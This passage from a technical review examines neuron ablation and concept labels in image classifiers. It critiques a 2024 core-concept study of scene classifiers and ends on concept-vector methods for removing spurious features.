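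The effect of removing selective neurons also depends on the layer's depth. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed neurons from a trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. Removing the most selective neurons first hurt overall accuracy less than removing neurons in random order in the early and middle layers, but more in the last group of layers. Most object detectors in the scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied are in the last convolutional layers, so the negative results from early layers provide little evidence about them.

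### The random-direction control

Zhou and colleagues summarised each neuron by the largest drop in accuracy that removing it caused in any class. This measure is biased upwards. Almost any change to a network will make it misclassify a few borderline images, so the largest of 365 drops will usually be above zero even if the change is meaningless. A fair comparison needs the same measurement for a meaningless change of the same size.

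Their control treats a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron:

1. Rotate the space at random, as in the 2017 test of Network Dissection, so that each new axis mixes all the neurons.
2. Set the value on one new axis to zero.
3. Rotate the space back and let the network continue as usual.

Steps 1 and 3 cancel out, so any damage comes from step 2. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, "bed" with an activation of 2.0 and "snow" with an activation of 0. Rotating by 45 degrees gives values of 1.41 and −1.41 on the new axes. Setting the second value to zero and rotating back gives 1.0 for both neurons, so the intervention has halved the response to the bed and created a response to snow that isn't there.

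In both an AlexNet and a ResNet18, removing a single neuron reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, though the difference in overall accuracy was tiny. The two kinds of removal would do about the same damage if the networks spread class information evenly over all directions, so some information about particular classes is concentrated in individual neurons.

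Training affects how much a class depends on single neurons. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with dropout on the last convolutional layer, which switched off a random half of its neurons in each training step. Single neurons in that layer mattered much less to individual classes, and fewer of them matched human concepts. The network's accuracy was 2 points lower.

Zhou and colleagues showed that neurons beat random directions, but this is a weak comparison because nobody would expect a random direction to represent beds. The result doesn't show whether neurons also beat well-chosen directions. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, propose a harder test, in which researchers would compare neurons selective for a feature, such as curves, with mixtures of neurons selective for the same feature. If removing a mixture hurt performance more on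 images of round objects, the network would be relying more on the mixture than on any one neuron.

### Twenty neurons for "ski resort"

In 2020, Bau and colleagues extended the experiment to larger sets of neurons in VGG-16, a convolutional network that they tested on the same 365 kinds of scene. They removed neurons from its last convolutional layer, which has 512, and did not retrain the network. For each class, they measured how well the network could still tell it from all the others:

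| Neurons removed | "Ski resort" against the rest (chance is 50%) | All 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | |
| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column is balanced accuracy, so a classifier that never predicted "ski resort" would score 50%. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%. Removing 20 neurons therefore leaves the network barely able to recognise ski resorts, but lowers overall accuracy by only 0.7 points.

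The last row shows the opposite test, in which only the 20 most important neurons were left in the layer. The network recognised ski resorts nearly as well as before but could hardly classify anything else. These 20 neurons are therefore close to sufficient for this class, as well as necessary, as long as the rest of the network stays intact. The pattern held across classes. Removing each class's 20 most important neurons reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

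### How well labels find the important neurons

Bau and colleagues removed each of the 512 neurons in turn and ranked them by how much each removal hurt recognition of "ski resort" in the training images. They then tested the top of the ranking on new images. The four neurons that mattered most had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees, but the labels weren't used to choose them, so the result doesn't show that someone could have found these neurons by looking for those labels.

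The experiment shows that the most damaging neurons have sensible labels, but not that neurons with sensible labels are damaging. Suppose that 40 of the 512 neurons have labels connected with ski resorts, including the four most damaging. Picking one of the 40 at random would give a 10% chance of getting one of those four. A direct test would compare the damage from removing neurons chosen by label with the damage from removing the same number chosen at random and the same number of the most damaging neurons. Guan and colleagues came closer to this in 2024 by scoring neurons against a class's core concepts before removing them.

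Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence on how well concept labels predict the effect of removing a neuron. For each neuron in an AlexNet, they compared the largest accuracy drop that its removal caused in any class with the neuron's best IoU with any concept. Removing neurons that matched a concept better tended to do more damage to some class, but this relationship was weaker than the one for class selectivity. The total size of a neuron's weights was also a good predictor, and computing it requires no concepts or images.

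They then tried to predict which class each neuron would affect most. They trained a simple classifier on the neurons of three networks and tested it on those of two others, which differed only in their random starting weights. It was right for 38.67% of neurons when it used their overlap with concepts and for 38.08% when it used their class selectivity, a difference of three of the 512 neurons in the two test layers.

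Picking one of 365 classes at random would succeed about 0.3% of the time, so concept overlap carries information about a neuron's role. Near misses, such as "bedroom" for "youth hostel", also count as errors. But the test is generous to labels, because the predictor had more information than a person who reads only the label "bed". It used each neuron's overlap with all 1,198 concepts, and it had learned from removals in other networks which concepts go with which classes.

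Concept overlap may correlate less strongly with damage to one class because concepts are useful for many classes. In scene classification, for example, trees help to identify parks and orchards as well as ski resorts. Bau and colleagues found that the neurons with the highest IoU were among the four most important neurons for many classes. Neurons that were important to only one class, or to none, matched concepts less well. Editing the neurons with the most reliable labels is therefore likely to cause the most side effects.

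### Choosing by label in an image generator

In another experiment, Bau and colleagues did choose neurons by label. They used a generative adversarial network, a type of network that produces images from random numbers, to produce outdoor scenes with churches. They ranked the neurons of one layer by their IoU with the trees in the generated images and removed the top 20. This reduced the number of tree pixels across 10,000 images by 53.3%.

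The removal was also fairly precise. Buildings stayed in place, and where a tree had covered part of a building, the new image showed walls and windows. The researchers also activated 20 "door" neurons at chosen positions. The generator usually added a door if the position was on a building, especially where there was already a window, but almost never if it was in the sky or on a tree.

This is much better evidence for labels than the ski resort experiment, because the labels alone determined which neurons to change. Leavitt and Morcos, who are sceptical of much work on single neurons, praise an earlier version of the experiment for testing whether changing particular neurons changes particular objects.

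The result does not carry over to classifiers, however. A generator produces the image from its neurons' activations, so a high IoU with trees already links a neuron to the output, whereas a classifier computes its activations from the image, so the IoU links a neuron only to the input. Removing "tree" neurons from the generator changes the number of trees, as their label suggests. But removing a "tree" neuron from a classifier changes the score of "ski resort" or "orchard", and it is impossible to tell from the label how much these scores depend on trees.

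Even in the generator, nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other neurons must have contributed to them. Bau and colleagues saw the same thing in a generator of kitchens, which could produce a large window without activating its "window" neuron.

### When two neurons carry the same concept

If several neurons carry the same information, removing one of them may have no effect. Suppose that neurons A and B both have an activation of 1.0 whenever a photograph contains a bed, and that other neurons add 1.5 to the "bedroom" logit. The only other class, "utility room", has a logit of 2.0. The table shows the "bedroom" logit for two ways in which the later layers might use A and B:

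| Neurons removed | Later layers use the larger activation | Later layers add the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| A | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the first case, removing either neuron alone changes nothing, but removing both changes the prediction to "utility room". A researcher who tested neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use beds. In the second case, removing one neuron lowers the logit by 1.0 but leaves the prediction at "bedroom", so a researcher who measured only accuracy would miss the neuron's influence.

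Redundancy of this kind may explain some of the conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues, in which selectivity seemed unimportant when the researchers removed neurons one at a time but mildly beneficial when they removed several together. Training with dropout can encourage redundancy, because a network that keeps the same information in several neurons still works when one of them is missing.

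Testing every set of neurons quickly becomes impractical as the sets get larger. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, which is manageable, but far too many sets of 20 to test. Shortcuts can miss redundant neurons. In the first case, ranking neurons by the damage each one causes when removed alone would put A and B at the bottom, and so would the first step of the sequential removal that Zhou and colleagues used.

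The ski resort experiment partly guards against this error, because Bau and colleagues also removed the 492 least important neurons all at once. If an important concept had been stored only in redundant neurons among those 492, removing them together would have caused a large drop in accuracy. Accuracy on "ski resort" fell by only 3.7 points, so that class probably had little of this hidden redundancy.

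### Needed by the network or needed to learn the task

Ablation has another limit that choosing better combinations of neurons cannot fix. It removes a neuron from a network whose other weights developed while that neuron was present. Heavy damage shows that this particular network needs the neuron, but a network trained differently might reach the same accuracy without any neuron like it.

To test the broader claim, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the training itself. They added a term for class selectivity to the loss:

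loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity of the neurons

A negative α penalises selectivity, so training looks for weights that classify well without selective neurons. A positive α rewards selectivity. They left the output layer out of the calculation, since its neurons have to be selective for classes. The results with a penalty were as follows:

| Network and data | Selectivity divided by | Change in accuracy |
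|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 | about −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 | −0.5 points |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. Networks therefore normally learn more selectivity than they need, and in one case the excess reduced accuracy.

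Training could have avoided the penalty by moving selectivity from single neurons to mixtures of neurons, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, so in the other layers training had reduced selectivity rather than just moved it to mixtures. In the last two, the most selective mixtures stayed about equally selective at every penalty strength. This matters here because most object detectors appear in the last layers.

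Ranadive and colleagues later found that the timing of the penalty matters. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with a much stronger penalty on the early and middle layers. Accuracy suffered throughout training when the penalty applied from the start, but networks penalized only after the first epoch (one pass through the training images) or later did about as well as those with no penalty. Selective neurons seem to help a network in the first stage of learning, even if it can do without most of them afterwards.

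These results are consistent with the removal experiments. Someone who wants to correct a particular classifier needs to know which neurons it relies on, and ablation is the right test for that. The training experiments are evidence against the more general claim that a network must develop class-selective neurons to recognise images well. They did not measure selectivity for concepts such as beds, so they do not show whether networks need concept neurons.

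### Removing groups of neurons

Because neurons can be redundant or polysemantic, some recent methods look for groups of neurons that work together. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a class's logit and works backwards through the layers. For each target neuron, it collects the 50 image patches that activate that neuron most, then looks for the neurons in the preceding layer whose removal would change this set the most.

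Testing every combination would take too long, so Cao and colleagues estimate each neuron's effect with integrated gradients. This method raises the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps, measures how sensitive the target is at each step, and multiplies the average sensitivity by the activation. They keep the 16 neurons with the largest effects and then treat those as targets too. They call them core concept neurons, but the name refers to their effect on a target neuron, not to the core concepts of a class.

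Neurons that respond to similar patches then form a group. GPT-4o, a language model that can process images, names each group based on its patches. As in the ski resort experiment, the labels come after the selection.

Cao and colleagues tested the selected neurons on 50 ImageNet classes by removing them and, separately, by removing all the other neurons. They repeated both tests with equal numbers of random neurons for comparison. The contrast was greatest in one of the last layers of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, where removing the selected neurons reduced accuracy to nearly zero and removing random ones had a minimal effect. Keeping only the selected neurons also preserved much more accuracy than keeping only random ones.

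NeurFlow also used the groups to investigate a suspected shortcut. Earlier research had found that a ResNet-50 tended to predict "bee" for images whose captions mentioned flower petals. Flowers and bees often appear together in photographs, so this correlation cannot show that the network uses petals to predict "bee". NeurFlow found separate groups of neurons for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Most images that the network had wrongly classified as "bee" strongly activated the petal and background groups. Removing these groups changed the predictions to other classes, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect.

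To check the labels, the researchers removed each group of neurons and found the images whose "bee" logit fell most. These images did contain the features named in the labels. This is good evidence that the groups influence the prediction and respond to something that accompanies petals or greenery. To show that the petals themselves cause the error, the researchers would need to remove only the petals from the photographs.

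In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compared grouping neurons by their activations with grouping them by their contributions to the output. These groups can differ a lot, since a very active neuron may lower the score of the predicted class. They used a small additional network to find sets of neurons in a ResNet-50 that tend to contribute together. For each class, they took the set that best tracked that class and removed the neurons with the most weight in it.

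Choosing neurons by their contributions eliminated a class with fewer removals than choosing them by their activations. Removing 2% of the neurons in a layer greatly reduced accuracy on the "black widow" spider class and left other classes largely unaffected. These results suggest that people who want to change a network's output should start from neurons' contributions rather than from what the neurons respond to most strongly.

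### Vision transformers and other recent networks

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, and many current image classifiers are vision transformers. These divide an image into patches and exchange information between them in every layer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, removed one neuron per layer from four such networks. They chose either the most active neuron in each layer or a path of neurons with a large estimated joint effect on the probability of the correct class. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

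| Network | Most active neurons | Most influential path |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −26.50 |

In three of the four networks, removing the most active neurons made almost no difference. This is a problem for methods that label neurons by their strongest activations and assume that these neurons drive the prediction. The path of neurons that mattered for a prediction can differ from image to image, so it is less useful for editing than a fixed set of neurons would be. Finding the path also requires the correct answer. However, Wang and colleagues found that images of the same class often share neurons on their paths, so a fixed set for each class may be possible.

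The gap between selected and random neurons also appears in transformers. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes a method that finds connected sets of neurons across layers. Across three vision transformers, removing these sets lowered accuracy by an average of 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random neurons. The paper reports accuracy instead of logits because transformers rescale their activations in each layer, which can shrink a difference in the logits even when the decision changes. *ReMem* (2025) found that the neurons in a transformer's upper layers with the most influence on the output were highly predictive of the class. By contrast, Melander and colleagues found removals less effective in a vision transformer than in convolutional networks, though contributions were still a better guide than activations. They suspect that their way of adding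 up contributions over image patches suits transformers less well.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) comes closer to choosing neurons by what they respond to. It identified neurons in a general-purpose audio network that were specific to certain classes. Removing 26 neurons shared by "classical" and "jazz" affected the classification of musical genres, while removing random neurons had no effect. On a second dataset, CREMA-D, removing random neurons caused small changes scattered over the classes, while removing class-specific neurons had a clearer effect on their own classes. Neurons chosen by their responses can therefore be influential. But these neurons responded to the classes themselves, and a neuron that responds to jazz is a more obvious candidate for influencing the "jazz" score than one that responds to a saxophone.

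## Finding and retraining neurons with core concepts: a study of scene classifiers

In the 2024 study that introduced core concepts, Guan and colleagues used concept labels to decide which neurons of a scene classifier to switch off, then used the same concepts to retrain it. They report in the abstract that core concepts improved the original network's performance by over 26%. That figure compares a network that saw only the photographs with a second classifier that apparently also had human annotations of them. The other gains in accuracy are between 1% and 4%, and the study lacks the controls needed to show that core concepts caused them.

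### Two kinds of core concept

The study starts from the concepts that annotators marked in photographs of each scene. To decide which of these belong to the scene, it uses ConceptNet, a knowledge graph (a database of concepts and the relations between them).

The paper cites an article by Stanojević and Kozorog, *Ka definiciji koncepta scene*, for the idea of a core concept. That article is about sociology, and its "scenes" are subcultures whose members communicate about things that matter to them. It doesn't support the idea that certain objects define a bedroom, so the paper's definitions have to be judged without it.

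The first kind, scoping core concepts, aims at broad coverage:

scoping core concepts of a scene = concepts that ConceptNet relates to the scene ∩ concepts marked in the scene's images

Suppose ConceptNet relates "bedroom" to beds, lamps and pyjamas, and annotators marked beds, lamps and radiators in the bedroom photographs. The scoping core concepts are then "bed" and "lamp".

The second kind, identifier core concepts, aims at what is specific to a scene. Guan and colleagues find them as follows:

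1. Take the scene's scoping core concepts and add up to two of the most frequent concepts in its images, whether or not ConceptNet relates them to the scene.
2. Keep the concepts that appear in at least p% of the scene's images.
3. Set p to the highest percentage at which no two scenes have the same list.

An invented dataset with only two scenes shows how this works. The table gives the share of images that contain each concept.

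| Concept | Bedrooms | Living rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 98% | 98% |
| Bed | 95% | 2% |
| Floor | 90% | 92% |
| Sofa | 10% | 88% |

When p is above 98, both lists are empty. From 98 down to 96, both contain only "wall". At 95, the bedroom list becomes "wall, bed" while the living room list is still "wall". The lists now differ, so the procedure stops, and the only identifier core concept of a living room is "wall".

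A real dataset has many more scenes, so p has to fall further and the lists get longer. Even then, the definition only requires that no two complete lists are identical, although the paper describes identifier core concepts as uniquely suited to a scene, such as "bed" and "nightstand" for "bedroom". All scenes also share the same p, so adding one scene to the dataset can change the core concepts of every other scene.

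The paper gives bed, cabinet, armchair, floor, wall, nightstand and lamp as an example of core concepts for "bedroom". Some of these hardly distinguish a bedroom from any other room.

### Assigning concepts to a neuron in each image

Network Dissection gives a neuron one label for the whole dataset. Guan and colleagues wanted to explain individual predictions, so they computed the IoU separately for each image. The same neuron can therefore have "bed" in one photograph and "curtain" in another. They tried three rules for deciding which concepts a neuron gets:

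- **Whole layer:** every concept with an IoU above zero.
- **Highest IoU:** only the best-matching concept.
- **Threshold:** find each neuron's best IoU in the image, take the lowest of these values, and keep every concept that scores higher than that.

The first rule is very permissive, because a neuron gets the concept "lamp" if a single active pixel falls on a lamp. The main network in the study, a ResNet-18, has 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer. Together, these neurons are probably active on nearly every object in a photograph, so the layer's combined list of concepts would be little more than a list of what the annotators had marked.

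The study also merged concepts with similar meanings, such as "armchair" and "chair". It represented concepts as points, with those that have similar relations in ConceptNet close together, and grouped nearby points into clusters. With the best settings, which produced 168 clusters, the neurons' IoU rose by 26.3%. This is a relative gain, since the paper's formula divides the increase by the original IoU, although the abstract describes it as "over 23% point". A gain of this size would raise the average IoU of 5.9% that Mu and Andreas had found with single concepts to about 7.5%. A comparison with random clusters of the same sizes would show how much of the gain depends on meaning.

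### Do core concepts explain mistakes?

Before intervening on any neurons, Guan and colleagues tested whether core concepts could explain the network's errors. They compared the concepts found in an image with the core concepts of a scene, using these two measures among others:

consistency = concepts found that are core / all core concepts of the scene

difference = concepts found that are not core / all core concepts of the scene

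If a network mistakes a bedroom for a utility room, the concepts found in the image should be more consistent with "utility room" than with "bedroom". Consistency was higher for the predicted scene than for the true scene in 78.5% of misclassified images using scoping core concepts and the whole-layer rule, compared with 43.0% using a simpler baseline, the top ten concepts of each scene. The paper presents this gap as evidence that core concepts explain errors better.

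Differences in list length could account for much of this gap. Suppose an image contains two core concepts of each scene, but the predicted scene has five in all and the true scene has ten. Consistency is then 40% for the predicted scene and 20% for the true one, although the image matches both equally well.

The published figures show that the scenes' lists of core concepts often differed in length. Consistency and difference add up to the number of concepts found divided by the number of core concepts. The number found is the same for both scenes, so if both measures are higher for the predicted scene, its list must be shorter. Consistency was higher for the predicted scene in 78.5% of misclassified images, and difference was higher in 87.3%, so both must have been higher in at least 65.8%. The predicted scene therefore had the shorter list in at least that share of the errors, which made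 high consistency easier to reach.

The baseline avoids this problem because every list has ten concepts, so a higher difference always means a lower consistency. The baseline's difference was higher for the predicted scene in 19.1% of misclassified images, which means these images matched the true scene better. Another 43.0% matched the predicted scene better, and the rest were ties. Errors therefore lean towards the scene whose usual contents are in the image, by about two to one. This is better evidence for the paper's idea than the 78.5%, although it comes from the method that core concepts were meant to outperform.

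The study compared images of the same scene that the network classified correctly with those it misclassified. Average consistency with the true scene, measured using identifier core concepts and the whole-layer rule, was 53.7% for the correctly classified images and 47.3% for the others. This gap may come from the photographs rather than the network. A bedroom photo that leaves out the bed and nightstand has fewer core concepts to find, and people would also find it harder to recognise.

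### The contribution score

To find the neurons that help or hinder the recognition of a scene, Guan and colleagues gave each neuron a contribution score:

score = Σ (core concepts assigned to the neuron − other concepts assigned to the neuron)

The sum runs over all images of the scene that the network classifies correctly. The paper calls high-scoring neurons "positive" and low-scoring ones "negative".

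This invented example uses the paper's list of seven core concepts for "bedroom". It involves a neuron that responds to beds and whatever lies on or near them, and three correctly classified photographs of bedrooms.

| Image | Concepts assigned to the neuron | Core | Other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bed, lamp, pillow | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | bed, pillow, cushion | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | bed, pillow, curtain, painting | 1 | 3 | −2 |
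| Total | | 4 | 6 | −2 |

The neuron responded to the bed in every image, but it scores −2 because pillows, cushions, curtains and paintings are not on the list. A neuron that responded only to walls and floors would score +2 in each image and +6 in total. With the shorter list of "bed" and "nightstand", the bed neuron's score would fall to −4. So whether a neuron looks helpful depends heavily on which list the researchers use.

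The score also leaves out the neuron's outgoing weight. The bed neuron would raise the "bedroom" logit if its weight to that logit were 0.5, and lower it if the weight were −0.5. Switching the neuron off would have opposite effects in the two cases, but its contribution score would be −2 in both.

In a ResNet-18, the weights from the last convolutional layer to the classes are easy to read, and Mu and Andreas had already used them to measure how much each neuron contributes to a class. The contribution score is therefore better understood as a hypothesis that neurons matching a scene's core concepts also support the prediction of that scene. Switching these neurons off can test the hypothesis if the comparison is fair.

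### Switching off positive and negative neurons

Guan and colleagues ran this test on a version of ADE20K with 22,210 images and 1,105 concepts, and on Opensurfaces, which has 25,329 consumer photographs annotated with surface properties such as material and colour. Disabling positive neurons lowered the network's accuracy on both datasets, and on ADE20K the drop tended to grow as they disabled more neurons. Disabling 20 negative neurons raised accuracy by about 1.3%.

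The paper treats these opposite effects as proof that core concepts identify important neurons, but it describes a different procedure for each group. On correctly classified images, the researchers disabled positive neurons and checked whether the prediction was still correct. On misclassified images, they disabled negative neurons and checked whether the prediction improved.

If they followed this description literally, accuracy could not rise on the images the network already classified correctly, and it could not fall on the ones it misclassified. Suppose that a network classifies 53 of 100 images correctly, and that disabling 20 random neurons changes its prediction for ten of the other 47. If just one of those ten new predictions happens to be right, accuracy rises from 53% to 54%, which is nearly as large as the reported gain.

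The paper is unclear about whether the 1.3% gain is absolute or relative, but it is small either way. The network's accuracy on ADE20K was 52.96%, so a gain of 1.3 percentage points would mean correcting fewer than 3% of the misclassified images, and a relative gain of 1.3% would mean correcting about half as many.

Guan and colleagues plotted the original accuracy and the results for positive and negative neurons under each kind of core concept, but they included no control with randomly chosen neurons. Even a random control might be too easy to beat, because it would include many neurons that are inactive in photographs of bedrooms, and removing those does nothing. Neurons with high scores are always active, since a neuron has to be active in these photographs to receive any concepts. A fairer comparison would use neurons that are equally active but have middling scores.

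The test also requires knowing which scene a misclassified photograph shows, because the neurons to disable are different for each scene's positive and negative sets. A user who needs the classifier to identify the scene would not have this information.

Comparing the two kinds of core concept is more informative, because both went through the same procedure. Neurons chosen with identifier core concepts had larger effects than those chosen with scoping core concepts, in both the positive and the negative group. So the choice of concepts had some effect on which neurons were selected. But this doesn't show that using either list is better than choosing neurons at random or by their weights.

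Results on Opensurfaces support the same conclusion. Disabling negative neurons improved accuracy less there than on ADE20K, although the network misclassified about 71% of the images and so had more errors to correct. The paper attributes this to Opensurfaces mostly labeling materials, which makes concepts such as "painted" and "wood" core for living rooms, offices and staircases alike. Such lists of core concepts are little help in identifying which neurons matter for a particular scene. The smaller drop from disabling positive neurons is weaker evidence, because a network that classifies only 29% of images correctly has less accuracy to lose.

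### Retraining with a core-concept loss

According to the paper, removing a few neurons is unlikely to correct many errors because the rest of the network stays fixed. Guan and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch with a second term in the loss:

total loss = scene loss + core-concept loss

core-concept loss = −Σ log P(c), one term for each core concept c in the image

Here P(c) is the probability the network assigns to the concept c. In the paper's example of a bedroom with a bed, an armchair and a fridge, the new loss focuses the network on the bed and the armchair. If the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to "bed" and 0.25 to "armchair", the core-concept loss is 0.69 + 1.39, or 2.08. The fridge adds nothing because it is not a core concept of "bedroom". To reduce the loss, the network has to learn features that reveal beds and armchairs, which may also help it recognise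 bedrooms.

ResNet-18's accuracy rose by 3.27% with this loss. Three other convolutional networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet, also improved with identifier core concepts, which did better than scoping core concepts. This is the study's firmest result on accuracy, because the networks had to classify the images themselves and nothing in the procedure guaranteed an improvement. The paper does not report how much accuracy varies between training runs. But if the loss had no effect and each network were equally likely to get better or worse, all four would improve only about 6% of the time.

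What the experiment leaves open is whether the concepts had to be core. Guan and colleagues compared training with scoping core concepts, with identifier core concepts and with no concepts at all. Any sensible extra labels might have helped as much, since they give the network more information about each photograph than the name of its scene. The following versions of the loss would separate the possible explanations:

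- **All marked concepts**, including the fridge. If this works as well, selecting core concepts is unnecessary.
- **The top ten concepts of each scene**, which the study had already used as a baseline for explanations. If this works as well, ConceptNet adds nothing.
- **Core lists exchanged between scenes**, so that bedrooms are trained on whichever core concepts of kitchens they happen to contain. If this works as well, the match between concept and scene is irrelevant.

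The gain also doesn't support the neuron labels. The core-concept loss has no term for individual neurons, their assigned concepts or their contribution scores, so a network could improve with it even if none of its neurons matched a concept. In 2020, Mu and Andreas asked whether training neurons to be more interpretable would make a network more accurate. The gain doesn't answer that question, because the loss trains the network to predict concepts without specifying how its neurons should represent them.

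### Where the 26.7% comes from

A third experiment produces the largest gain. It leaves ResNet-18 unchanged and adds a second classifier, though the paper also calls this retraining. The second classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Guan and colleagues chose an SVM over another neural network to avoid introducing new unexplained factors.

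The SVM used three types of input: the explanation measures, such as consistency and difference; the mean reciprocal rank; and the hidden states of ResNet-18, which are its activations for the image. The mean reciprocal rank combines the measures across all scenes. For example, if "bedroom" ranks first on one measure, second on another and fourth on a third, its mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or 0.58.

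| Classifier | ADE20K | Opensurfaces |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.96% | 29.26% |
| SVM with scoping core concepts | 66.54% | 31.62% |
| SVM with identifier core concepts | 67.11% | 32.27% |

The best result on ADE20K is 14.15 percentage points above ResNet-18. This is a relative gain of 26.7% (14.15/52.96), which the abstract reports as "over 26%" and a reader could easily mistake for a gain of 26 points. On Opensurfaces, the same method gained 3.01 points, or 10.3% in relative terms.

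A bigger problem is that the two classifiers apparently received different information. To assign concepts to a neuron in an image, the method compares the neuron's active region with human annotations of that image. The explanation measures depend on these concepts, so the SVM seems to need annotations of every photograph it classifies, whereas ResNet-18 receives only the pixels. Recognising a bedroom is much easier once a person has outlined a bed and a nightstand. A new photograph from a user would not have these outlines.

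The concept set could have given away even more, because the 1,105 concepts from ADE20K include the names of scenes. If Guan and colleagues left these in, "bedroom" might have been among the concepts found in a photograph of a bedroom, and the SVM would have received the answer as an input. This probably did not happen in any simple way, because a classifier with direct access to the answer should score much higher than the SVM's 67%.

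The two classifiers may also have been trained on different data. Guan and colleagues don't say which images their ResNet-18 was trained on. Mu and Andreas, whose version of ADE20K they use, studied a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a different collection of scenes. If Guan and colleagues used that network, the SVM had an advantage because it was fitted to ADE20K, and training a new classifier on the hidden states would probably have raised accuracy even without any concepts.

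The paper also doesn't describe the SVM's train-test split. By definition, the core concepts are drawn from the whole dataset, so annotations of the test images would have helped determine the lists. This probably matters much less than giving the SVM the annotations of the image it has to classify.

These doubts follow from the published text and formulas. The paper links to its code, which could show what the SVM actually received and how the researchers trained the baseline. A few more rows in the table of results would have dealt with most of them:

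| Input to the SVM | What its accuracy would show |
|---|---|
| Hidden states only | How much comes from fitting a new classifier to the dataset |
| Human annotations only | How well the marked objects identify the scene without the network |
| Hidden states and explanation measures from shuffled core lists | Whether it matters which concepts belong to which scene |
| Hidden states and explanation measures from automatic outlines | What the method could gain on a new photograph |

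The first row is the most important. If an SVM with only hidden states reached 65%, core concepts would account for about two of the 14 points. If it stayed at 53%, nearly the whole gain would come from the explanation measures, although the human annotations might still account for most of that gain. The two kinds of core concept give nearly the same accuracy, 66.54% and 67.11%, so most of the gain probably comes from something they share. Both use the hidden states, the annotations and the general idea of comparing an image with a list of typical concepts.

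### Later work and a fair test

No replication or direct follow-up of the study seems to have appeared. The closest later work concerns the accuracy of neuron labels, not of classifiers. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) also studies a scene classifier and ADE20K. It labels the neurons of a ResNet50V2's last hidden layer by concept induction, then estimates how often the labels are wrong. It checks these estimates on ADE20K images whose annotations crowd workers had improved, but does not test whether the neurons matter to the class.

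A fair test of the contribution score would take fairly little work, because ResNet-18 is a small network and the datasets already exist. Researchers could compute the scores on half of the images, then switch off the 20 neurons that score highest for "bedroom" and measure how well the network still tells bedrooms from other scenes, as Bau and colleagues did for ski resorts. This measurement should use all of the other half of the images, including those the network had misclassified. They could repeat the test with three other sets of 20 neurons: random ones, ones with middling scores that are as active as the top scorers, and those with the largest average activation times weight for "bedroom".

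If the highest-scoring neurons did more damage than equally active ones, core concepts would help identify what drives the class. The neurons chosen by activation times weight would probably do the most damage. In that case, core concepts would still help explain why those neurons matter, but an engineer would not need them to find the neurons.

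## Retraining a classifier with concept annotations

The core-concept loss that Guan and colleagues added to training improved all four of their networks, but other informative labels might have helped just as much. Most other work on training with concepts aims more narrowly to stop a classifier from using a particular spurious feature, such as a timestamp in the corner of a photograph. Success is easier to measure here because researchers can add the timestamp to test images and see how far accuracy falls.

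A classifier retrained with concept annotations may improve simply because it had more training or more information about the images. A fair comparison gives a second network the same training and information, but not the right concept.

### Concept vectors as a training tool

A concept may involve many neurons, so several methods represent it as a concept vector, a direction in a layer's activation space. Kim and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2018 to explain trained networks. They recorded a layer's activations for images with a concept, such as stripes, and for images without it, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept vector is perpendicular to the boundary between them. In a layer with two neurons, the vector (1, 0) means the concept raises the first neuron's activation and leaves the second unchanged.

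Anders and colleagues used concept vectors to correct classifiers in a framework called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), published in 2022. Artefacts here are spurious features such as timestamps, or hospital tags on X-rays. Annotators only have to say which images contain the artefact, not where it is. One version of ClArC suppresses the artefact at test time, without retraining. Another, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to every image's activations during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished network:

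new activations = old activations + γ × concept vector

The method chooses γ separately for each image, so that the image's value along the vector matches the average for images with the artefact. Suppose the vector is (1, 0) and images with a timestamp average 3.0 on the first neuron. For a clean photograph with activations (0.5, 2.0), γ is 2.5 and the new activations are (3.0, 2.0). The later layers then receive a timestamp signal for every training image, so the signal no longer helps distinguish the classes.

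Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, proposed a more direct method, RR-ClArC, which adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = (gradient of the output · concept vector)²

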